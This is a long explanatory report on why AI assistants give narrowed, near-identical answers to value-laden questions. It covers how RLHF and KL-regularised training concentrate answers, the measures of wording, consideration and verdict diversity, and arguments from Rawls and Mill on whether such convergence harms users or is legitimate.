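# Narrowed AI Answers on Value-Laden Questions: Harm or Legitimate Convergence

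## What narrowed answers are and how training produces them

A value-laden question is one whose answer depends at least partly on what matters morally or politically. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to give nearly the same answer each time they are asked such a question. In this report, narrowed answers are those that vary less, across repeated tries or across models, than the answers of thoughtful people or of the raw models from which companies build the assistants. Researchers disagree about whether narrowing is a fault. Some think it erases minority views that an informed person can reasonably hold, and makes users think alike. Others see it as a sign of confidence, consistency and safety in a system that many people consult.

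Suppose a researcher wants to ask a language model whether you should report a friend who kept claiming a small housing benefit for a few months after she stopped qualifying for it. A base model, which has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant, only continues text, so the researcher has to present the question as, say, a post on an advice forum and let the model write the reply. Over a thousand tries, the replies will include advice to leave it alone, to report her, and to talk to her first, and a few will be off topic. If the researcher asks the assistant built on that model the same question a thousand times, nearly all the replies may be the same courteous paragraph with the same conclusion.

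Narrowing occurs in the model's answer distribution, which is every answer it could give, each with its probability. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) pictures this as a tree of all possible texts, where the familiar assistant's replies occupy only certain paths and refusals, other personas and gibberish occupy others. Nobody can inspect the whole tree, so researchers sample from it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used about 1.35 million calls to put the same 18 moral dilemmas to ten frontier models. Each call had no memory of the others and ran at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

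*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) posed a question similar to the one about the friend, whether to report wrongdoing by someone more or less close to the witness, but ran each prompt only once. That design can show how the answer shifts with the severity of the wrong or the closeness of the relationship, but not how much it would vary if the same prompt were run again.

### Wording, considerations and verdict

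An answer can narrow in its wording, in its considerations (the reasons and viewpoints it mentions) or in its verdict (the position it takes, such as yes, no or no position). Each needs its own measure, and a lot of confusion in the debate comes from mistaking one measure for another.

Researchers often use embeddings to measure variety in wording. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The researcher embeds every sampled reply and averages the similarity over all pairs; a high average means little variety. Embeddings also reflect topic and meaning, so some studies add a plain count such as the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

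To count the distinct considerations in a sample of replies, a person or a judging model lists the reasons in each reply and merges those that amount to the same reason. Merging requires judgement, because "the sum is small" and "she needed the money" might be one consideration or two. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has no meaning until someone has chosen which differences matter, and this seems right for any count of viewpoints.

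The standard measure of variation in verdicts is entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over the verdicts, where p is each verdict's share of the replies. It is zero when every reply gives the same verdict and highest when all verdicts are equally common. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied a version of this to moral and subjective scenarios with three possible outcomes (two opposing answers and no clear stance), so the maximum was ln 3, or about 1.10. The four models were generally consistent across repeated tries, but they were prompted to avoid neutrality, and the study drew only six replies per scenario. A model that gives a minority verdict one time in ten will still give six identical verdicts about 53% of the time, so zero entropy across six replies is weak evidence that a model's verdicts have collapsed to one.

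These measures can move independently. Suppose a thousand replies all advise silence about the friend, some in the voice of a lawyer and some in that of an aunt. Wording varies widely and the entropy of verdicts is zero. Now suppose that every reply follows one template, with the same remarks on loyalty and fairness, and that half end "you should report her" and half "you should not". The embeddings will be almost identical, since the texts differ by a word, while the entropy of verdicts is as high as two options allow. Or suppose that every reply sets out the same eight considerations and declines to choose. Each reply is then broad, the sample as a whole contains nothing that a single reply does not, and the verdict, "no position", never changes. (Variety inside one answer and variety across answers correspond to two different ideals, Overton and distributional pluralism.)

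Entropy is also limited, because it ignores content. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that when the items are whole replies, entropy treats two near-duplicates as being just as different as two opposed arguments. The paper therefore pairs entropy with a measure of similarity. So readers can't conclude much about minority views from a finding that "diversity fell" unless they know which of the three quantities fell.

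### From raters' choices to rewards

Companies turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first learns to imitate good replies. It then produces pairs of replies to the same prompt, and human raters mark the one they prefer. These choices are the preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from them to give any reply a numerical score, called the reward, which is higher for replies that raters tend to choose. Finally, the assistant learns to produce replies that earn high rewards.

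The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between choices and rewards. It assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Only the gap between them matters, and the gap equals the logarithm of the odds. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

An assistant that simply maximises its average reward will give the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a 51 to 49 split among raters: each reply that takes the minority side forgoes a little reward, so the best policy never takes it. Developers soften this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the assistant's replies, of the logarithm of the new probability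 divided by the old. It is zero when nothing has changed. A coefficient β sets its weight, so the assistant learns to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The best solution has a simple form. Write p(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the assistant's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is the sum over all answers of

q(y) × [r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y))].

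Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −β ln[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. Up to a constant, then, the whole objective is −β times the KL divergence between q and a distribution proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β). A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer gets a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

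### How 60% becomes 98.6%

Suppose the base model answers "leave it alone" (A) 55% of the time and "report her" (B) 45% of the time. (In practice, training usually starts from a model that has already been through the imitation step; the base model stands in for it here.) Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer A, and that β is 0.1. Dividing the reward gap of 0.405 by 0.1 gives 4.05, and exp(4.05), or 1.5 to the tenth power, is about 58. Training multiplies the base odds of A by 58, from 55 to 45, or 1.22, to about 70 to 1. The assistant now gives A 98.6% of the time, and the entropy of its verdicts has dropped from 0.69, almost the maximum for two options, to 0.07.

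The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 64.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 73.3% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 90.3% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.98% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, at the bottom of this table or below it. In their example, with β at 0.1, an 80 to 20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% for the majority's answer. They prove that the same optimum holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that fits the assistant to the preference data without a separate reward model.

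The base model's leaning has surprisingly little effect. If the base model had favoured reporting the friend (B) by 80 to 20, the assistant would still give A about 93.5% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two answers end up equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. In the example, the base model would have to favour B by about 58 to 1 to cancel the raters' modest preference for A.

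The formula applies to whole replies. It also holds for verdicts if all replies with the same verdict receive the same reward, because the probability of each is then multiplied by the same factor. But raters also care about tone and layout, and the same exponent applies to those preferences. If raters prefer one of two synonyms 55 to 45, and the model initially uses both equally, the split becomes 88 to 12 at β = 0.1. This may be part of why wording narrows so visibly. When Slocum and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write short stories about a doctor, the doctor often had the same name.

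### Preference collapse, and what to blame for it

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the assistant virtually disregards what the minority of raters prefer, preference collapse. A small β can cause it. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a preference above 70% among raters ends above 99% in the assistant. Their main analysis concerns another cause, an imbalance in the starting model. At β = 1, the assistant matches the raters only if the starting model is evenly divided between the two answers. If the starting model puts almost all its probability on one answer, the raters' views have little effect. In experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they found that the starting model was very often that lopsided between two sampled replies, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in reply length are responsible, because each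 added word lowers a text's probability. If so, the experiment is better evidence about which wordings survive training than about which verdicts do.

Papers that start from the same formula disagree about which part of it causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only opposing that pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but that probability can be tiny. In the 80 to 20 example, the minority answer keeps about one reply in a million. Without the penalty it would get none, so it seems more accurate to say that the penalty limits collapse but that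 developers usually set it too low to preserve much variety. Slocum and colleagues do have a point about the penalty's design, since one coefficient controls both how close the assistant stays to the starting model and how widely its answers spread. Their remedy uses a separate coefficient for each.

These accounts agree on the broader point with GX-Chen and colleagues, who show that under common settings the ideal solution is itself concentrated on one answer. More computing power, better data and flawless optimisation would only bring the assistant closer to that solution.

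If the objective is the cause, a different objective should restore some variety, and Xiao and colleagues tested this. They replaced the penalty with one whose optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences. Used alone, the new penalty degraded the text, and in one sample the model repeated a single word dozens of times. A compromise that kept the old penalty for improbable text reduced the mismatch between assistant and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These are small, old models and the improvement is partial, but it is in the direction the theory predicts. Slocum and colleagues also saw quality decline as they pushed towards strict proportionality, so fluent text may require some narrowing.

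Two caveats apply to the 98.6% figure. First, the size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, and Xiao and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit their comparisons. β may therefore partly correct a badly scaled reward and cause much less distortion than the table suggests. Second, and more important for the dispute about harm, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Where they are right, favouring the majority removes errors, much as a majority vote would. But the formula gives the same result whether a 40% minority disagrees after careful thought or clicks carelessly.

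### What the derivation leaves out

Narrowing can begin before raters' choices affect training. Developers often train a new model to imitate the output of existing assistants, and a model that copies them faithfully will also copy their narrowness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through post-training and found a steep loss of diversity at the imitation step in the version trained on the output of two other models. When the training data came from broader sources, the sharpest loss came later, during direct preference optimization (DPO).

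The derivation also depends on the answers having different rewards. When two answers earn the same reward, the factor exp(reward/β) is the same for both, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. A good answer that the starting model rarely gave therefore stays rare relative to a common answer with the same reward.

Without a KL penalty, even that protection disappears. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study training in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. They prove that every distribution confined to right answers achieves the same maximal score, so a model that always gives one right answer scores as well as a model that spreads its replies over twenty. Chance then determines which right answer the model comes to favor. At each step, the common algorithm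 GRPO samples a batch of replies and strengthens those that score above the batch's average. A right answer that happens to appear more often is strengthened more, and so appears even more often in the next batch. One that becomes rare enough hardly appears at all. In batches of eight, an answer with a probability of 2% appears in about 15% of batches, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. In Lochab and colleagues' toy setting, with three right answers that started out equally likely, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

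Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach a milder conclusion about GRPO. In their analysis, it preserves the proportions among right answers on average, and those proportions erode only because sampling is random. The two papers appear to disagree because they model a training step differently, but neither finds anything in the reward that would protect variety.

Those results come from mathematics and puzzles, where answers can be checked. They apply to moral questions when developers score answers against a rubric. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which experts wrote detailed marking criteria. A judge model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria met minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. The criteria cover considerations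 and trade-offs and leave room for several defensible resolutions. A reply that weighs loyalty, the small sum and fairness to other claimants, and then advises reporting the friend, could score the same as one that weighs the same things and advises silence. Such a reward increases with each further consideration, while the verdict depends on the starting model's leaning and on chance in the early training batches.

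## The case that narrowing is a harm

Critics of narrowing think that training removes good answers as well as poor ones, and they give four arguments for calling this a harm. They argue that narrowing wrongs the people whose views disappear, that it damages inquiry, that it gives one adviser an influence over a whole population that no human adviser has, and that the view that remains may have survived because of accidents of training. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept any one and reject the rest.

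### Erasing defensible views

The argument from erasure begins with the fact that careful people disagree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked why free, informed people who reason in good faith still reach opposed conclusions about morals and politics. Bias and ignorance explain some of this disagreement, but Rawls thought much of it would remain without them because of ordinary difficulties he called the burdens of judgement. Evidence can conflict and be hard to assess. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts like fairness are vague, so hard cases call for interpretation. People also weigh evidence and values differently because their experiences of life differ. Each side of a question often has different kinds of considerations in its favour, which are hard to assess together. No society has room for every value,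 so people must choose among things they cherish.

Two people may know everything about the rent of the friend who kept claiming housing benefit, the sum and the rules, and still disagree about whether to report her, because one gives more weight to loyalty and the other to fairness towards other claimants. More facts would not settle their disagreement. Each view is defensible, meaning an informed person can hold it without an error of fact or reasoning. A question is contested if it has two or more incompatible defensible answers.

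Rawls concluded that reasonable people will not use the state to repress views that others reasonably hold. He was writing about political power, not advisers, so critics of narrowing need two more premises to apply his conclusion to AI assistants. The first is that an assistant that always gives the same verdict on a contested question presents everyone who disagrees as mistaken. The second is that a widely used assistant wrongs people by doing so. Both are open to challenge. An assistant can give its verdict and add that many thoughtful people disagree, which hardly presents them as mistaken. A newspaper columnist who takes the same side every week wrongs nobody, partly because readers know the columnist has a side and they can buy another paper. The second premise is more plausible if users take the assistant for a neutral source and have no real alternative to it.

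One objection is that variety has no value in itself. That seems right, but the argument does not assume otherwise. An assistant that chose at random between "report her" and "leave it alone" would give the most varied verdicts possible, yet neither camp would have reason to feel respected. An assistant also does not wrong people who believe the earth is flat by never agreeing with them. Narrowing counts as erasure only if a defensible view is lost. Most of the empirical work on narrowing measures only diversity, and a fall in diversity is not enough to show such a loss.

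Some of the best evidence that AI answers leave out defensible outlooks comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta. The team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose a favourite among four replies to each. Three of the replies expressed different values, and the fourth was the default reply of a Llama model. The values varied along two dimensions that researchers have long used to compare countries: traditional and religious versus secular, and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus personal autonomy. In the paper's example of the first, a user is struggling with a loss, and one reply speaks of the support of faith while another says that healing takes time. The team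 then gave the same requests to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which values each reply expressed.

In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both dimensions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, autonomy-minded corner, which contains only 41% of people's scores. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because people's scores cluster around the middle and the main analysis excludes every case where a participant liked the default Llama reply best. That exclusion probably makes people look less like the models than they are. The requests were everyday ones, so the study is better evidence about the outlook behind ordinary help than about verdicts on moral questions. Still, comforting a grieving person through her faith involves no error of fact or reasoning, so an assistant that almost never does it has dropped a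 defensible way of helping.

### Dissent and inquiry

Dissent may be worth preserving for everyone's sake, even if no view has a right to a hearing. John Stuart Mill gave four grounds for this in *On Liberty* (1859). The dissenting opinion may be true, and those who silence it assume that they cannot be wrong. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth, since the prevailing opinion is rarely the whole truth. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it. In time they will also forget what it means and repeat it as a formula that no longer affects how they live.

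The last two grounds matter most here because they hold even if the majority is right. If reporting the friend is correct, a user who has only ever received the standard paragraph has the right answer but doesn't understand it well enough to defend it, because she has never met the case for silence and seen why it fails. Mill worried about social pressure as much as about law, so his argument applies to an assistant more easily than Rawls's does. He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not just from their own teachers in the teachers' words. An assistant that summarises a view it never endorses falls short of that standard, even if the summary is fair.

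*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion piece in a cognitive science journal, argues that societies solve problems and adapt better when their members differ in language, perspective and ways of reasoning. It builds on Mill's claim that we learn a subject by "hearing what can be said about it by persons of every variety of opinion". Language models learn what is frequent in their training text and smooth over what is rare. People then write and think with the models' help, their text becomes training data for later models, and the range of expression and thought shrinks further. Sourati and colleagues also worry that models could come to define what counts as "credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning".

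The article does not treat diversity as free. Too much of it makes coordination and communication harder, and a standard language can protect speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice. Some of its evidence also bears only loosely on views. For instance, when a model polishes people's writing, it becomes harder to guess the writer's politics, age or gender from the text. That is a loss of information about the writer, who may keep her politics all the same. (Experiments on whether users' opinions change are a separate body of evidence.)

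Scientists have also agreed too early. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes the long dispute over whether stomach acid or a bacterium caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. A few people continued it, and in the 1980s they showed that an infection was responsible. Drawing on cases like this and on mathematical models of research communities, the paper claims that groups whose members think differently have three advantages. They search more of the possible answers, they keep unpopular hypotheses alive long enough to test them, and they let cautious members guard accuracy while bolder ones take risks, which a single researcher can rarely do at once.

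They want developers to get the same benefits by building teams of AI systems with different training data and designs. They think telling one model to play devil's advocate would not be enough, because its criticisms come from the same training as its mistakes. Mill makes a similar point about teachers, but for a different reason.

It is less clear how far this applies to moral questions. Singer and Garzino Demo are writing about discovery, and evidence could reveal what causes ulcers. Both papers also rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. The theorem assumes that all the solvers score solutions in the same way. People who disagree about reporting the friend disagree about how to score the options, so the theorem gives little support to variety on contested questions.

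Mill's argument does not depend on the theorem, and history supports it better. In 1867 he moved in Parliament to give women the vote and lost by 196 to 73. If raters had split in those proportions, training a model on their judgments at typical settings would have almost eliminated the minority's answer. However, Mill's argument requires only that dissent survive somewhere in public life, not that every adviser voice it. A single columnist or priest who never voices dissent does not threaten inquiry.

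### One adviser for a whole population

An assistant differs from a columnist or a priest in the number of people it advises. If a thousand people each ask a different human adviser about a friend like this one, and 70% of advisers recommend silence while 30% recommend reporting, about 300 people will be advised to report. If two of the thousand compare notes, there is a 42% chance that they heard opposite advice, which gives them something to discuss. A person who asks three advisers has a 63% chance of hearing both views.

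Now suppose all thousand people ask one narrowed assistant whose raters split 70 to 30 against reporting. Suppose also that the starting model was evenly divided and that β, the weight on staying close to that model, was 0.1. By the formula for the trained model's answers, the assistant recommends reporting about once in 4,800 replies. Most likely all thousand people hear the same advice, so they learn nothing by comparing what they were told. Yet each reply, taken alone, may be as good as anything a human adviser would have said. The argument rests mainly on the premise that a practice can be harmless in each instance and harmful in total. It also assumes that people do not get the missing view from elsewhere.

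The scale argument is stronger when it concerns what happens after an error than when it concerns the number of people misled. If the question has a right answer and the majority holds it, the human advisers mislead 300 people and the assistant almost none. If the minority is right, the figures are 700 and nearly 1,000. The narrowed assistant therefore misleads fewer people on average whenever the majority is more likely right than wrong, which gives some support to defenders of monoculture (the situation in which many people rely on one system, or on several that give the same answers). But when the majority is wrong, human advisers still leave a few hundred people with the correct view who can persuade the others, while the assistant leaves hardly any. On a contested question there is no error to count, and the harm is that some 300 people never meet a view they might have found more convincing.

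A user who dislikes one company's assistant can try another's, which would restore much of the lost variety if assistants differed as much as human advisers do. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that they do. The researchers tested repetition on 100 of about 26,000 real queries that have many good answers, which they had collected from a public set of chatbot conversations. In their main results, 25 models answered each of the 100 queries 50 times. They compared replies by the similarity of their embeddings, where 1 is the highest possible score. Within a single model, the average similarity between replies to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

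Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. The 50 most similar replies to each query came from about eight different models on average.

Few of these queries are value-laden. Creative writing accounts for 58.0% of the collection, value-laden questions for 2.3% and controversial ones for 2.5% (a query can belong to several categories), so the last two make up at most about 1,250 queries. Some of these are not requests for a verdict. In one example, the user asks for strong arguments for why some people allow the death penalty, so a dozen replies that all argued that side would be doing what the user asked.

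The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. They found that replies to the same query that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", score about 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two replies are nearly identical, even though replies to unrelated queries typically score only about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for unrelated queries as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Some convergence remains on the stricter comparison, since ordinary pairs of replies to one query exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither team had a usable sample of human answers, so neither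 could say whether people would have varied more. Two opposite moral verdicts can also have almost identical embeddings, so no threshold on this scale shows that verdicts agree.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measures agreement by counting exact matches between one-word answers, without using embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one thing in each of 96 categories, usually eight times each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers given. "Oak" was 95% of the answers for a tree, and "serendipity" was 46% of the answers when the models were asked simply to pick a word. Answers other than the favourite were predictable too. For example, 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup were mustard.

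Parikh could compare the models with people for 20 categories, using published records of the first answer American undergraduates gave when listing members of each category. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. "Country" was one of the exceptions, because two thirds of the students named their own. Parikh cautions that this is not a matched experiment. The students were writing lists, around 2004, and the 20 categories are skewed towards those with an obvious favourite. The gap is wide enough that these differences probably do not explain all of it.

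He concludes that someone who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". This seems right for trees and condiments. For moral questions it is a guess, because one-word answers give no reasons and leaving a tree out of the answers wrongs nobody. The prompt closest to ethics, "Name a virtue", gave one of the most varied results in the census, with "honesty" at only 23%. The survey by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to whether changing provider helps, because it is about values. All 21 models leaned the same way when they answered in English. They leaned less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security. A user looking for a different outlook may therefore sometimes do better to change language than to change provider.

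### Whose preferences survive

Even someone who wants a single answer can question why it should be the one the assistant gives. In the earlier worked example, 60% of raters preferred silence about the friend, and the trained assistant recommended it 98.6% of the time. If the raters had instead preferred reporting by the same margin, with nothing else changed, the assistant would recommend silence only about 2% of the time, even though nobody had found a new reason for either answer. A company might get raters who prefer reporting by recruiting in another country or by wording its instructions differently.

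The argument from arbitrariness is that a different, equally sensible choice of raters or data would have left a different answer after narrowing, and that there is no good reason to give everyone an answer that depends on such a choice. A human adviser's views are also accidents of upbringing, but advisers have different upbringings, so the accidents partly cancel out. A single narrowed assistant spreads the same accident to everyone, so this argument is stronger when combined with the one about scale.

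Raters can also choose only among the replies they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies at a time from a model, as companies usually do, only 15% of the sets contained a reply with traditional values, and 30% contained one that stressed security. A rater who wanted such a reply usually had no way to record that preference. The team then tried four common methods of steering a model towards these values. None worked well on ordinary sampled replies, even when the replies came from 21 different models. But the models could express the missing values. When the team asked one model for four replies that "represent diverse values", coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security, and all four methods worked better on the resulting data. So a company could easily offer its raters a wider choice, and ordinary sampling leaves these values out for a reason unrelated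 to their merit.

Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human judgements on each item, far more than usual, and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores followed the average human rating less well where people disagreed or rated the replies about equally. This is what we would expect if the arbitrariness argument is right, because a reward model that scores equally good replies differently makes training prefer one for no reason. But a reward model with no particular fault would show some of the same drop, because correlations fall almost automatically when the items differ little in human ratings.

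One small case in the census looks like pure accident. Parikh traced the rise of a rare word, "serendipity", through the training of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never produced it in 199 tries, but after the imitation stage it was the most common response, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used at that stage, but a simulated random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause.

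Most of the census does not fit that pattern. Among the few words most popular across all the models, Parikh found that the open base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Much of the convergence therefore comes from the text that models learn from before raters are involved. Critics reply that this text is also a skewed sample of humanity. Sourati and colleagues argue that it overrepresents English-speaking, wealthy countries, and cite studies in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered questionnaires on values and morals a thousand times. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of respondents in rich Western democracies.

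None of this shows that the surviving view is worse than its rivals. When raters prefer an answer by 60 to 40, the majority may have noticed something the minority missed, and researchers can test whether the answers that survive tend to be better supported. If they are, the choice of raters matters less than critics fear. But when two answers are equally well supported, the make-up of the rater pool can determine which one nearly every user hears.

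## The case that narrowing is legitimate convergence

Defenders of narrowing can accept that training turns a 60% majority among raters into 98.6% of an assistant's replies and still deny that this harms anyone. They argue that a competent adviser gives the same answer each time when the reasons favour it, that people in the same situation should get the same advice, that developers have good reason to remove some answers, and that much of the variety lost in training was error or irrelevance. Separate work, mostly about hiring, responds to the worry that too many people rely on one system.

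### Confidence

A good pharmacist tells every customer who asks that antibiotics don't cure colds, and nobody wants her to vary her answer to represent the customers who disagree. Some value-laden questions also have only one defensible answer. A parent who asks whether to humiliate a child for spilling milk should hear no every time.

The argument also applies when the reasons are more evenly balanced. Suppose they make it 60% likely that silence about the friend is right. An adviser who always recommends silence then has a 60% chance of being right. If she instead varies her advice in proportion to the doubt, recommending silence in 60% of her replies and reporting in the other 40%, she is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

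A critic may rightly say that an adviser who is 60% sure should not sound certain, but an adviser can give the same verdict every time and still express doubt. A weather forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely says "60%" to everyone who asks, rather than telling six callers in ten that it will rain and the other four that it will stay dry. An assistant can likewise write "probably leave it alone, though it's close" in every reply. Its verdicts then have zero entropy, and each reply still expresses the doubt. If a model instead writes "you must report her" in half its replies and "you must not" in the other half, its verdicts have the highest entropy possible for two options, yet every reply is overconfident. Giving one verdict 98.6% of the time is therefore not the same as claiming to be 98.6% sure, and anyone who accuses an assistant of overconfidence needs evidence from the wording of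 its replies.

The calculation assumes that one answer is right and that the favored answer has about a 60% chance of being it. The share of raters who prefer an answer doesn't measure that chance, since raters can split 60 to 40 over tone or out of habit. Also, giving the same answer every time is a sign of competence only if the adviser would have answered differently had the reasons been different.

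Some evidence suggests that models respond to how clear a case is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models on everyday conflicts of the kind people post to the Reddit forum Am I The Asshole to ask who was in the wrong. When the researchers reran the same prompt, the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, as a defender of narrowing would expect.

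*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) is less encouraging. It scored models' explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral development, a scale on which higher stages appeal to general principles and lower ones to rules or approval. People tend to reason at different stages in different kinds of dilemma, but the models' average scores varied little, from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people). The paper concludes that the output depends on training and not on the problem. The scores don't establish this, because someone could appeal to general principles in all six dilemmas and still reach verdicts that fit each one. But if models appeal to general principles whatever the problem, those appeals are poor evidence that a repeated verdict rests on good reasons.

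### Consistency

Suppose two people in different towns each have a friend like this one, and both ask an assistant that recommends silence 60% of the time. They have a 48% chance of getting opposite advice. One claimant may then face an investigation and the other not, and nobody could give a reason for the difference. Courts try to treat similar cases the same way partly to avoid such unexplained differences.

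Random verdicts do not show people the range of defensible views, because each user sees one answer and learns of the other only by asking again or comparing answers with other users. Two human advisers who disagree at least believe what they say and can defend it, whereas two samples from the same model differ only by chance. Random verdicts also let users keep asking until they get the answer they want. A user who wants to hear "report her" and tries three times has a 78% chance of getting it at least once.

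These are good reasons for a stable answer, but they do not show that the answer should take a side. An assistant that always sets out the cases for reporting and for silence, without recommending either, treats the two users equally, and so does one that always recommends reporting.

Current assistants also fall short of this ideal. Two people with the same dilemma rarely describe it in the same words, so a model needs to be consistent across different descriptions as well as across reruns of one prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, superficial changes to the text altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is largely within the range that reruns alone would produce. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view altered 24.3%. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) prompted several models to judge slightly different scenarios from one ethical stance and used a logic-based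 check to find contradictions. It reports significant inconsistency even within a single school of thought. A model can therefore give nearly the same answer every time to one description of a dilemma and the opposite answer to another. These findings weaken consistency as a defence of the current narrowing, though they are no objection to consistency as an aim.

### Intended and unintended narrowing

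Developers remove some answers on purpose. If someone asks how to punish a partner for wanting to leave, an assistant should never endorse cruelty. Even one endorsement in a thousand replies would be too many, since a million such questions would produce a thousand endorsements.

Rios-Sialer, whose paper mostly argues against narrowing, accepts this. In the paper's toxicity example, developers want every reply to score zero, and a model that reaches zero has undergone "healthy mode collapse" (mode collapse is when a model concentrates on a few kinds of output). But training is not selective, and Rios-Sialer expects "emergent homogenization", an unintended loss of variety, to come with it.

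Rewards apply to whole replies, so if the cruel replies that raters mark down also tend to be blunt, training will make bluntness rarer, even in kind replies. The same could happen to a moral outlook that often appears alongside rudeness in the training sample.

Rios-Sialer's own experiment shows a narrow default but not its source. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for a very short love story about a nurse and collected 201 stories. Judging models scored almost none of the nurses as male and 99% of the couples as different-sex. Safety hardly requires this pattern, but the experiment did not include the base model, so the pattern could come from the text the model first learned from, safety training, or another part of post-training.

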